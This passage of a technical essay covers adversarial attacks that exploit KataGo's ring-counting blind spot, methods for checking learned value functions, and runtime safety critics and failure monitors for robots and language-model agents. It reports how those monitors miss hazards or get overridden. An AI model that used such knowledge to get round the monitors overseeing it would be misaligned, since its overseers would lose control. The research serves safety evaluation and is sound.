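David Wu, KataGo's creator, offered an explanation in the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, a forum post about the attack. KataGo's network was convolutional, so in each layer every point on the board exchanges information only with its neighbours. Such a network can count a group's liberties by passing partial totals from stone to stone. This works for a chain or a branching shape, but in a ring the totals can keep going round, so the network counts the same liberties two or three times and a doomed group looks safe. Consistent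 with this, breaking the ring usually removes the error even when the other relevant features of the position stay the same. Large rings whose survival is in doubt probably occur in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games, so the network had little pressure to learn a better method. Wu was more than 70 percent confident in this general picture.

The explanation has two parts, the architecture and the rarity of rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the first in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which distant points can exchange information directly. The program reached the level of top professionals and won two of three games against professional players. The original adversary, which had never played it, still won 2.5 percent of games. After further training against the new program, the adversary won 78 percent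 of games at 65,536 visits. A human expert also beat the program with a ring, as shown on *Vision transformer*, a web page about the experiment.

The weakness therefore doesn't require convolution. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that learns only from games against itself has an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side learns that a ring is vulnerable or loses games for building one. KataGo switched to transformer models in 2026, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that this alone will make it robust.

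### Does more search remove the error?

With unlimited search, KataGo could play out every continuation and would not need a critic. More search also helps within practical limits. Wang and colleagues selected ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. At 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them.

But the adversary can also adapt to the search. When it trained against versions of KataGo that searched longer, it learned to set traps that became inescapable earlier, so KataGo had to look further ahead to see the capture. The researchers gave KataGo 1 billion visits to find a saving move in five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

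Search has this limit because it relies on the same value head. Looking ten moves ahead replaces the estimate for the current position with estimates for later positions, which contain the same error if the ring is still on the board. The search corrects the error only if it follows the right line as far as the capture. It also puts more effort into lines that the network scores highly, so it may put little into a line with a low score.

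People can carry out the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat anyone. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that deliberately chaotic, weak-looking play can now beat the strongest programs, even while giving them nine stones. This was a remark rather than a test, but it agrees with Pelrine's results.

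### Training against the attacks

If rings are too rare in the training data, adding them should help. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its training games from positions with rings. After some months, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the retrained KataGo, even when KataGo searched only 32 visits per move. Anyone who had tested the new network against only this known attack would have concluded that the problem was solved.

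When Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired network, it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings. Tseng and colleagues tested later networks and a more thorough defence. KataGo and an adversary trained in turn for nine rounds, with KataGo learning to resist the latest attack and the adversary learning to get around the repair.

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits | Attack's win rate |
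|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, network of December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, network of December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, network of May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
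| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, as if it could recapture one. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. *Positional adversarial training*, another page of the project, describes one such game move by move. KataGo's estimated probability of winning had reached 98 percent by move 24, and it made the first disastrous gift at move 344.

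The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the table almost never won once KataGo searched 4,096 visits, whereas the original attack had won 97 percent of games at that level against the undefended network. But the two adversaries that beat the nine-round version still needed only 26 percent and less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train it.

Each repair also generalised poorly. The rings in successive attacks differ in size, position and the shape of the group inside them. A human who understands one of them can avoid them all with about the same effort. KataGo's network had to learn the variants more or less separately, and the next adversary found one that the training had not covered. After nine rounds KataGo rarely lost to any of the earlier adversaries, but this was poor evidence of how it would do against the next one.

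Wang and colleagues say Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. They point to training methods from poker and to training with a population of different opponents, either of which may leave fewer such gaps than self-play does. In other respects Go should be an easy case, because the program is far stronger than any human, the attacker has only a few hundred possible moves per turn, and the program's training is meant to teach it to withstand an opponent. A critic for a robot or a coding agent has to cover many more kinds of situations, usually with less training on each.

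Tseng and colleagues think that training a program against enough varied attacks might eventually protect it, since learning to resist any one known attack takes little computing power. In the nine-round defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. The researchers suggest looking for more efficient ways to generate varied attacks, or letting the defended program keep learning while someone attacks it. In their experiments and those of Wang and colleagues, the program under attack stayed fixed while the adversary learned.

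## How can a learned value function be checked?

An evaluator can bound how often an agent fails by running it, and can sometimes prove that it never fails if the equations of motion are also available. Most checks between these two extremes test whether the conclusion someone wants to draw from the critic's numbers holds, which is often easier to establish than whether the numbers themselves are right.

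### Counting failures

If an agent fails on a share p of runs, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 percent at p ≈ 3/n, so after n clean runs the evaluator can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The same arithmetic applies when the evaluator counts states where a barrier condition holds, as in the validity figures on CartPole. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes three million clean runs, or nearly six years of testing if each run lasts a minute.

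The bound assumes that the evaluator chose the agent before the test. Suppose a team trains twenty agents that each fail on 1 percent of runs, and gives each of them 300 test runs. Each agent has about a 5 percent chance of passing without a failure, but the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. If the team deploys an agent that passed and reports its clean record, the stated confidence is wrong. It is also wrong if the team retrains an agent after a failure and tests it again on the same starting states.

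The bound also applies only to the distribution the runs came from. The repaired version of KataGo lost none of its 50 games against the original ring adversary, which puts its loss rate against that adversary below about 6 percent. A retrained adversary then won 47 percent of games. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the new opponent changed the distribution.

### Moving the threshold

An engineer can also use failed runs to set a critic's threshold. Suppose a critic has learned the reachability value W, the lowest safety margin that the agent will ever encounter. The engineer draws n starting states, runs the policy from each, and records the highest W among the starting states whose runs failed. Only states with a W above that threshold then count as safe.

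This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use fresh data to correct a model's output without assuming anything about the model. The guarantee follows from the symmetry between the n old states and one new state, all drawn independently from the same distribution. The new state can look safe and fail only if its value is higher than that of every other state that failed. Each of the n + 1 states is equally likely to be in that position, so the probability is at most 1/(n + 1). With 999 test runs, at most 0.1 percent of new draws will look safe and fail, averaged over all the test samples the engineer might have drawn. For the sample actually drawn, the 95 percent bound is again about 3/n.

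This rule becomes useless if the critic gives its highest value to even one doomed state in the sample, because then no state counts as safe. The engineer can instead ignore the k worst failures and place the threshold at the next one, which weakens the guarantee to (k + 1)/(n + 1). Lin and Bansal analysed this trade-off in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) and applied the method to collision avoidance among several vehicles and to landing a rocket.

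The percentage covers all draws, including those the critic rejects. If only one draw in twenty is above the threshold, a 0.1 percent risk overall can mean that 2 percent of the accepted states fail. The engineer can avoid this by drawing a second sample from the accepted states alone. The method adjusts only the threshold, so if the critic ranks a doomed state above a safe one, the method can't correct the ranking and can reject the doomed state only by rejecting the safe one too.

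### Testing a policy on another policy's data

Both checks require running the new policy, which may be dangerous. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates the new policy's value from runs already recorded under a different policy. The basic method, importance sampling, weights each recorded run by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it.

Suppose the records come from the coin-tosser in the corridor, and the new policy always goes right. From cell 3, the coin-tosser goes right twice in a quarter of its runs. The new policy always does this, so these runs get a weight of 4, and all other runs get a weight of 0. The weighted average is 4 × 1/4 = 1, which is the new policy's true probability of reaching the exit.

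The weights grow exponentially with the length of the run. If the exit were ten steps away, only one recorded run in 1,024 would provide any information about the new policy, and reaching a standard error of 0.05 would take about 400,000 runs. At fifty steps, one run in 10^15 would be informative.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh turned such estimates into confidence bounds in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). They cap very large weights, which would otherwise dominate the average. If rewards are never negative, capping can only lower the expected estimate, so a lower bound on the policy's value stays valid. If the estimate is of a cost, lowering it makes the policy look safer than it is. An engineer who wants to bound the risk of failure should therefore compute a lower bound on the probability of success and subtract it from 1.

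A critic can help here without anyone having to trust it. Doubly robust estimators, which Jiang and Li introduced to reinforcement learning in 2016, start from the critic's prediction and use the weighted data only to correct its errors. If the old policy's action probabilities are known, and it had some chance of taking every action that the new policy takes, a bad critic makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

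### Turning the condition into a query

Formal verification requires a description of the dynamics f, either as formulas or as another neural network. The engineer can then ask whether there is a state x with

h(x) ≥ 0 and h(f(x, π(x))) < (1 − α)h(x).

For a critic V with threshold R, h is V − R. A second query checks whether any unsafe state has h(x) ≥ 0. For each query, the verifier returns a counterexample, a proof that none exists, or no answer within the time limit. If both queries end in a proof, the policy is safe from every state where h(x) ≥ 0, however inaccurate the critic's values are.

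Satisfiability solvers treat the query as a logic problem over real numbers. A ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, so each additional unit doubles the number of combinations of cases. Solvers rule out most combinations without examining them one by one, but in the worst case their running time still grows exponentially with the number of units.

Branch and bound avoids exact reasoning where a rough estimate is enough. Suppose that the amount by which the barrier condition holds works out as

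F(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5x + 0.1

for x between −1 and 1. The verifier has to show that F is positive throughout. A ReLU unit never outputs less than 0, and −0.5x is at least −0.5, so F is at least −0.4. That proves nothing. The verifier therefore splits the interval at zero. On the right half, F is exactly 0.5x + 0.1, and on the left half it is −1.5x + 0.1. Both are at least 0.1, which completes the proof.

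A better estimate would have made the split unnecessary. ReLU(x) is never less than 0.5x, and using 0.5x as the lower bound instead of 0 cancels the −0.5x and gives F ≥ 0.1. The verifier α,β-CROWN, described in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), searches for such lines automatically. It first looks for a counterexample by following the gradient towards violations. If it finds none, it bounds every nonlinear step in the policy, the dynamics and the certificate above and below with straight lines, then combines these into one bound for the whole expression. Where that bound is inconclusive, it splits the region and repeats, processing tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

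Linear bound propagation can be much faster than satisfiability solvers. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) checked the same trained barrier functions with their own bounding method and with the solver dReal. For two networks with two layers of 64 units, their method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 11 and 30 minutes. On two further networks, including one with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, their method finished in 25 and 145 seconds, while dReal ran out of time. The hardest of their six benchmarks took their method 36 minutes and about three million regions. The method split regions mostly where the barrier function or the margin in its condition was close to zero.

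Tighter bounds reduce the number of pieces. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) bounds how sharply the certificate can curve. This makes each piece slower to process but rules out many more pieces.

Xinyu Wang (2023), in *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied branch and bound directly to a learned value function. The network approximated a safety value like W, and the verifier checked whether it met the barrier conditions for a pendulum. Training then continued with extra data from the regions where the check failed. The verifier needs equations for the pendulum. The tutorial by Wang and colleagues recommends reinforcement learning for safety values mainly when the system is available only as a black box, and then the verifier has no equations to use.

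### One loop in full

Few networks pass such a check the first time, so researchers put the verifier inside a training loop. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, did this for a simulated spacecraft docking with another. The state has two position variables and two velocity variables. The 12-kilogram craft can push with up to 1 newton in each direction and must stay below a speed limit that falls from about 0.22 metres per second 10 metres from the target to 0.2 at the target.

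Ordinary training with PPO produced controllers that docked reliably but often broke the speed limit. The researchers tested controllers of seven network sizes, running each 4,000 times. A controller with two layers of 32 units docked every time but stayed within the limit on only 5 percent of runs. One with two layers of 64 units docked and stayed within the limit on every run, which puts its failure rate below about 0.075 percent for starting states like those in the test. But the researchers wanted a proof that covered every starting state in a region.

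They trained a second network, V, as a certificate. It has to meet three conditions:

- V is at most 1 at every starting state;
- V is at least 1.00001 at every unsafe state;
- wherever V is at most 1 and the craft has not yet docked, V falls by at least 0.0000001 at the next step.

Like the reach-avoid certificates of Žikelić and colleagues, V shows that the craft never reaches an unsafe state and that it eventually docks. The proof gives only a loose bound on when it docks, because with a drop this small, V could take ten million steps to fall by one unit.

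The loop starts with a controller that has two layers of 20 units and was trained by PPO. In the first stage of each round, the certificate and the controller train together on sampled states until no sampled state violates a condition. In the second stage, the solver Marabou searches the whole region for a violation. The query contains 160 ReLU units, 40 from the controller and 120 from the certificate, whose 60 units appear once for the current state and once for the next. If Marabou finds a violation, the loop adds points around it to the training data, because training on a single point might fix only that point. Both networks then train again at a lower learning rate. The loop ends when Marabou proves that no violation exists, or after 12 hours.

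In this form the loop almost never succeeded, producing only one verified certificate, for starting positions in a square 2 metres wide. Mandal and colleagues then fixed V by hand to −10 at the target and 1.2 in the unsafe region. The second condition then held automatically, and the network only had to learn the values in between. With this change, all five attempts succeeded for a square 4 metres wide, taking 1.9 hours on average. Two of five succeeded for 6 metres, and none succeeded for 8 metres within the time limit.

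Chaining certificates extends the area they cover. Each new controller and certificate only have to bring the craft into the region that the previous pair already covers. Five such pairs covered a square 22 metres wide. The fastest attempt took 5.7 hours in total, counting only the fastest of the five parallel attempts at each earlier stage.

The certified controller differs from the one PPO produced, because the loop changed it until it could pass. The proof does not use the PPO critic. The required drop in V is about the smallest change that single precision can represent near 1, so a proof about exact arithmetic might not cover the network as it runs.

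Li and colleagues also find that this kind of loop often needs a carefully chosen starting point and can produce networks that are slow to verify. They prefer certified training, which uses the verifier's bound as the training objective and so improves the worst case over a whole region instead of at single points. The resulting model for a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor was five times faster to verify.

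An earlier method, from Luo and Ma's *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), used no verifier. It trained a policy, a barrier certificate and a model of the dynamics together. Starting from a policy that was safe but earned little reward, the agent explored only where the current certificate held, used the new data to improve its model, and then enlarged the certified region. It had no safety violations during training on pendulum and cart-pole tasks with two to four state variables, whereas earlier methods needed at least 80 unsafe runs on the pendulum. But the method searched for states that broke the certificate's conditions by random walk, which could miss some, and it estimated the model's error from the spread among several networks. Luo and Ma call this estimate heuristic, so the absence of safety violations is experimental evidence rather than proof.

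### How large a system can be verified?

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compared six verification tools on the problems from a 2025 competition for systems with neural-network controllers. These tools compute a region that contains every state the system could reach after each step, instead of using certificates. They then check that the region avoids the unsafe states and ends up at the goal. The proof therefore covers a fixed number of steps. The table adds two of Mandal and colleagues' results for comparison.

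| System | State variables | What the proof covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 steps | 0.5 seconds |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 steps | 2.4 seconds |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 steps | 13 seconds |
| Navigation, first version | 4 | 30 steps | 4.4 minutes |
| Quadrotor | 12 | No tool succeeded on 50 steps | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | No tool succeeded on 40 steps | – |
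| Spacecraft docking, 4-metre square | 4 | The whole run until docking | 1.9 hours on average |
| Spacecraft docking, 22-metre square | 4 | The whole run until docking | 5.7 hours at best |

The first four times are those of the fastest tool. The number of variables isn't the only thing that matters, since cruise control, with six, took half a second, while every tool that could attempt docking, with four, failed. Mandal and colleagues could verify a docking task partly because they were free to change the controller. The competition tools had to take the controller as it was, as would someone checking a finished agent.

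Much larger systems can be certified if they are monotone, meaning that raising any state variable never lowers any variable at the next step. In a monotone traffic network, for example, adding cars to one road never leaves fewer cars on any road later. The unsafe set must also be monotone, so that adding cars to an unsafe state leaves it unsafe. Under these conditions, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659. They needed only a simulator, not the equations behind it.

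Monotonicity lets one simulator call check a whole box of states. If a certificate B rises with every variable and low values mean safe, the highest value B can take after one step from anywhere in the box is its value after a step from the top corner. If that value is within the safe limit, the condition holds for the entire box. Under certain assumptions, the number of simulator calls grows only in proportion to the number of variables, whereas a grid with just two points per variable would need 2^1,000 points for the traffic network.

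Most controlled robots are not monotone. A controller that pushes left when the robot drifts right makes a higher position lead to a lower velocity, which violates monotonicity. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. In general, though, the larger system includes behaviour that the original never shows, so the check can fail even when the original system is safe.

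*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) reuses certificates proved for a smaller network to verify a large one made of similar parts with similar connections. These results show that proofs can cover systems with thousands of variables, but they depend on features that a general-purpose agent's task is unlikely to have.

The networks in these proofs are also small. The one with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units has about 66,000 weights, whereas even the small critic in SPPO, the method that estimates a value only for the prompt, has 1.5 billion parameters. A critic for a language model also reads text, and nobody has equations for text like those for a spacecraft.

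### A model to prove things about

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending this kind of proof to powerful AI systems in general. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The paper's co-authors include Barrett, who also worked on the docking and competition papers, and Abate, who also co-wrote Vertovec and colleagues' study.

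The docking task fits this framework well. The world model is a set of standard equations for relative motion in orbit, and the specification is a speed limit and a docking region. Both existed before anyone trained a network. The dispute is about tasks for which no such model and specification exist.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof concerns symbols, and applies to the world only as far as its model of the world is accurate. The dangers people worry about most, such as an AI system helping to create a pathogen or manipulating people, involve biology and human behaviour, which nobody can model in the necessary detail. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the present state of the world precisely enough to use it. Dickson also doubts that more capable AI will remove these obstacles soon.

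Proponents reply that the model doesn't have to be exact. It can list everything that might happen next, and the proof then has to hold for every possibility. Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the proposal, responded to critics in early 2025. She stressed that the guarantees are always relative to a model and that the approach can start with limited applications, where useful models are feasible.

A more cautious model allows more possible next states, which reduces the number of states the certificate can cover, as Luo and Ma describe for their small tasks. For a drone in gusty wind, allowing for a wide range of gusts might rule out some airspace. For an agent that writes emails, allowing for every possible reaction from the reader would probably rule out every email.

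Proofs are becoming easier to find. *LLM2Cert* (2026) has language models write certificates and then checks them with satisfiability solvers or with the proof assistant Lean, whose small core program accepts only complete proofs. Nobody has to trust the model that wrote the certificate, and a Lean proof is exact, so rounding is not a concern in the statement it proves. This supports the proponents' view that AI can do much of the work. But Lean can't check whether the equations it is given describe the right system. *LLM2Cert* also notes that high-dimensional test problems are scarce and that nearly all existing ones are polynomial.

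The proposal seems most practical for software agents when the world model describes the computer the agent uses. If a coding agent has no permission to delete a certain file, an engineer can try to prove that the operating system enforces this. The world model is the operating system's code, and the specification is one sentence long. Such a proof would hold for any agent and any critic, because it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. It would not cover files the agent must be allowed to change, where safety still depends on the agent's choices.

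## Can a critic warn of danger while the agent acts?

A critic that is too inaccurate to prove anything may still work as an alarm. Each time the agent proposes an action, a program looks up the critic's estimate for it and steps in if the estimate is bad. The usual rule is:

execute the proposed action a if Q_risk(s, a) ≤ ε; otherwise execute a fallback action.

Q_risk is a safety critic, which estimates the probability that the agent will eventually fail after taking action a in state s, and ε is a threshold. The fallback can be a stop, a corrected version of the action, or a separate policy trained to recover from dangerous situations. This is the safety filter from control theory, with a learned estimate in place of the certificate. The filter can allow a dangerous action, block a harmless one, or correctly detect danger but still fail to prevent the accident.

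### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a warehouse robot proposes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. The critic gives each action a risk score. The scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 for safe actions and 3 for dangerous ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. This is a good critic, with an AUC of 0.98.

| Threshold | Dangerous actions missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
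|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 135 | 27% |
| 2 | 16 | 2,273 | 3.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 15,850 | 0.6% |

Most alarms are false at every threshold because safe actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 adds about 63 false alarms for each additional danger caught. Lowering it from 2 to 1 adds 999 for each additional danger, which is worthwhile only if an accident is worse than 999 needless interventions.

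False alarms also add up over a run. At a threshold of 2, the filter blocks 2.3 percent of safe actions. If its errors were independent, 99 percent of harmless runs of 200 actions would contain at least one false alarm. Real errors tend to cluster, so fewer runs would be interrupted, but the interruptions would last longer.

### The first safety critics

Safety critics had precursors in 2005 and 2008, but the deep-learning versions date from 2020. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a critic where failures were tolerable, then used it while the agent learned a harder task. The critic's training target is 1 in a failed state, and otherwise the discount factor γ times its own estimate for the next state and action. The agent samples several actions, discards those whose predicted risk is above a threshold, and chooses among the rest. If none passes,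 it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

A simulated four-legged robot learning to walk faster fell in about 5 percent of attempts with the critic and about three times as often without it. A simulated hand turning a cube dropped it least often with the critic, but turned it better without one. In a third task, the agent could reach its goal by crossing a narrow bridge between lava pits or by taking a detour. It took the detour when the threshold was 0.05 and the bridge when the threshold was 0.2.

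Srinivasan and colleagues also proved that the filtered policy stays below the threshold, but the proof assumes an exact critic and training data that cover everything the agent later encounters. It also assumes that every state outside the unsafe set has an action that can lead to another state outside it. This assumption excludes irrecoverable states like the corridor's slope, which are the main reason to predict failure in advance.

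*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) added a recovery policy trained to reduce the critic's predicted risk. This policy takes over whenever the predicted risk of a proposed action exceeds the threshold. Training for both the critic and the recovery policy starts with recorded examples of failure. The method achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method in simulation, and 3 times as many on a physical surgical robot. The other methods often completed about as many tasks but with many more violations.

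When violations occurred, the recovery policy was already in control in 83 to 86 percent of cases in a maze, and in 95 to 98 percent in a task of lifting one block without toppling others. In these tasks the critic usually gave a warning, but the recovery failed. On the physical robot, the recovery policy was not in control during any of the violations, so there the critic failed to warn of the danger.

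Some recoveries may have failed because the warning came too late. The maze experiments used γ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15. A collision certain to happen in three steps has a discounted risk of 0.5³ = 0.125, which is below the threshold, so even an exact critic could warn only two steps ahead. In one version of the block task, γ = 0.85 and a threshold of 0.35 allowed six steps of warning. A higher γ would give earlier warnings, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that raising it too far spread the predicted risk over so much of the maze that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

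*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains the critic to overestimate risk. The method reverses the penalty from conservative Q-learning to raise the predicted risk of the current policy's actions and lower that of recorded ones. Failures during training fell by up to 50 percent compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task performance. A stricter limit on failures slowed learning. Even with the limit set to zero, the agent failed quite a few times, mostly early in training, while the critic was still inaccurate. An agent that learns about failure only from a failure signal has to fail sometimes to get any data.

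### An obstacle missing from the critic's input

More recent filters often use a robot's world model, here a neural network that predicts how a scene will change. The world model compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, called a latent, which the filter uses to judge actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested what happens when the latent omits the danger.

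In their simulation, a ball must cross a U-shaped maze with a block at a random position. The block appears only in the camera image. The fallback is to brake, and an action counts as a hazard if the ball hits a wall or the block despite braking immediately afterward. The researchers used conformal prediction to set each filter's threshold to accept about 2 percent of hazards. They compared the world model's own latent, a version also trained to predict the safety labels, and a separate encoder trained on those labels alone.

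| Filter | Goals reached | Runs ending in wall contact | Runs ending in block contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Exact positions from the simulator | 74% | 3% | 0% |
| World model's latent | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Latent also trained on safety labels | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The filter with the separate encoder prevented most contacts, and the agent reached the goal no less often in runs where the block did not cut it off. The other two learned filters also prevented contacts, but mainly by stopping the ball. The world model's latent contained almost no information about the block. In each of 600 test pairs, two scenes differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter that used this latent classified both scenes the same way in every pair.

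Its overall miss rate was still 1.8 percent, as intended, but it missed 15 percent of the hazards caused by the block. Walls caused enough of the other hazards to hide this in the average. A calibrated threshold therefore doesn't guarantee a low miss rate for each kind of danger.

Hazards were also common in this test, making up 17 percent of the recorded actions. At that rate, about 55 percent of the separate encoder's interventions are justified. If only one action in 1,000 were a hazard and the error rates stayed the same, 0.6 percent of its interventions would be justified.

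### Failure detectors for robots

General-purpose robot policies called vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They learn mostly from demonstrations, so they often have no critic. *SAFE* (2025) adds a substitute after the policy is trained, a small network that takes the policy's internal features and outputs a failure score. The only label is whether the whole run succeeded. One version is trained to predict this final outcome at every step, so its score estimates the probability that the run will fail, which makes it a value function trained on Monte Carlo returns.

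In simulation, the detectors had an average AUC of 0.81 to 0.82 on tasks used in training and 0.77 to 0.78 on new ones. A simpler method, which measured how far the features were from those of earlier runs, reached 0.81 and 0.74, so the advantage of *SAFE* was mostly on new tasks. But an AUC of 0.78 is low for an alarm. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, as in the warehouse example, a detector with that AUC and false alarms on 5 percent of successful runs would catch only about 29 percent of failures.

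The threshold is set on successful runs to limit the share of them that raise an alarm. Mootz and colleagues instead limited the share of hazards missed. Calibration can limit either error rate, but the other then depends on how well the detector separates safe cases from dangerous ones. Either limit also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which is doubtful on a new task. *SAFECAST* (2026) therefore studies whether adding deliberately altered scenes to training and calibration makes such detectors more robust.

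Other detectors are designed to explain the alarm or raise it sooner. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) splits a policy's activations into features with names such as "gripper near the bowl". If the feature for closing the gripper is active but "gripper near the bowl" is not, the monitor can report that the policy decided to close the gripper too early. For one policy, the named features detected failures about as well as the full activations (AUC 0.991 against 0.988), with half the false alarms. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) trains probes on the policy's activations and evaluates monitors on how early and how reliably they detect failures. In *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), the monitor predicts the consequences of a proposed action before the robot carries it out.

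Someone or something still has to respond to the alarm. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives an example in which a robot carrying a mug may need to set it down on a suitable surface before it can safely wait. The survey also notes that a single sensor fault can disable both the check and the fallback if they share the sensor. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026), retreating from the hazard kept task success much higher than holding still did. Making the smallest possible correction left more danger without improving task success, probably because it kept the robot's load close to the hazard.

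### Barrier functions for text

A similar filter can act on a language model as it generates text. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and a classifier supplies a score h that is negative for harmful text. The filter removes every token that would violate the barrier condition h(next text) ≥ (1 − α)h(text). With α = 0.5 and a current score of 0.8, the next token may lower the score to 0.4 but no further.

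Two difficulties that robots face don't arise with text. The dynamics are known exactly, because the next state is the old text plus one token, and there is always an admissible action, because ending the answer leaves the text and its score unchanged. Any classifier that gives negative scores to harmful texts, finished or unfinished, is therefore a valid control barrier function. But the guarantee covers only the classifier's score, so the filter lets through any harmful text that the classifier scores as positive.

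An agent that acts in the world can't rely on ending its answer to prevent harm. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out that a language model steering a car towards an obstacle can cause a crash by refusing to act. They define failure by the output's consequences instead of its wording. Their critic is a small language model that estimates the reachability value (the lowest safety margin still to come) from a description of the situation. The same model also generates the fallback action.

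In simulated driving, they compared it with a common kind of guardrail, which stops the agent if its next action would lead directly to failure. This guardrail had the lowest failure rate because the simulation ended whenever it stopped the car, but it didn't help more runs reach the goal. One of the recovery policies they tried reached the goal in 82 percent of runs when it drove the whole way, but adding a recovery policy to the guardrail hardly helped, because the guardrail intervened too late. In the corridor, this check would allow the step onto the slope, because the agent would not yet be in the pit.

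The critic of Pandya and colleagues overestimated its fallback. It flagged only 56 percent of the proposed actions from which the fallback would have failed to recover. When the small model drove the whole way, it reached the goal in 77 percent of runs and failed in 19 percent.

They also had the filter advise a simulated human driver, played by another language model. Failures fell from 55 to 25 percent of runs and successes rose from 45 to 64 percent, with the filter intervening at 62 percent of time steps. With a driver who followed only advice that sounded urgent, failures fell from 68 to 57 percent. In these tests, a program with access to the exact positions gave the filter the correct steering choice, so the results show when the filter intervened and how well it persuaded the driver, but not whether it could find the right manoeuvre.

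In a simulated online shop, the agent had to bring a cart's total below a $50 budget by removing at most five items. The trained model succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, up from five before training. GPT-4o, a much larger model, also succeeded with seven without special training.

Results on computer tasks are weaker. *OSGuard* (2026) adds hazards to tasks that an agent can normally complete. A guardrail reduced the share of runs that finished the task unsafely from 37.8 to 33.3 percent, while safe successes stayed at 62.2 percent. The guardrail changed the outcome of only three runs, correcting one unsafe run, stopping another, and stopping one that would have succeeded. A correct verdict also doesn't help if the rest of the system overrides it. In *SafeBranch* (2026), a language-model critic for household agents rightly rejected a step, but the system executed the step anyway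 because it couldn't carry out the proposed repair.

These systems differ in what counts as the state and in who decides what is unsafe:

| System | State | Unsafe set | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues, walking robot | State of the simulated robot | The robot has fallen | Failure signal from the simulator |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, physical robot | Camera image | The arm touches an obstacle | A network trained to detect collisions |
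| Mootz and colleagues | Compressed camera images, position and speed | Contact during the action or the braking | Simulator |
| *SAFE* | The policy's internal features so far | Runs that end in failure | One label per finished run |
| Text filter | Text so far | Texts with a negative score | Whoever labelled the classifier's examples |
| Pandya and colleagues, driving | Written description of the scene | Collisions and leaving the road | Distances measured in the simulator |
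| Pandya and colleagues, shopping | Text of the web page | Cart over budget | Budget minus cart total |
| *OSGuard* | The computer during the task | Violations of added safety constraints | The benchmark's designers |

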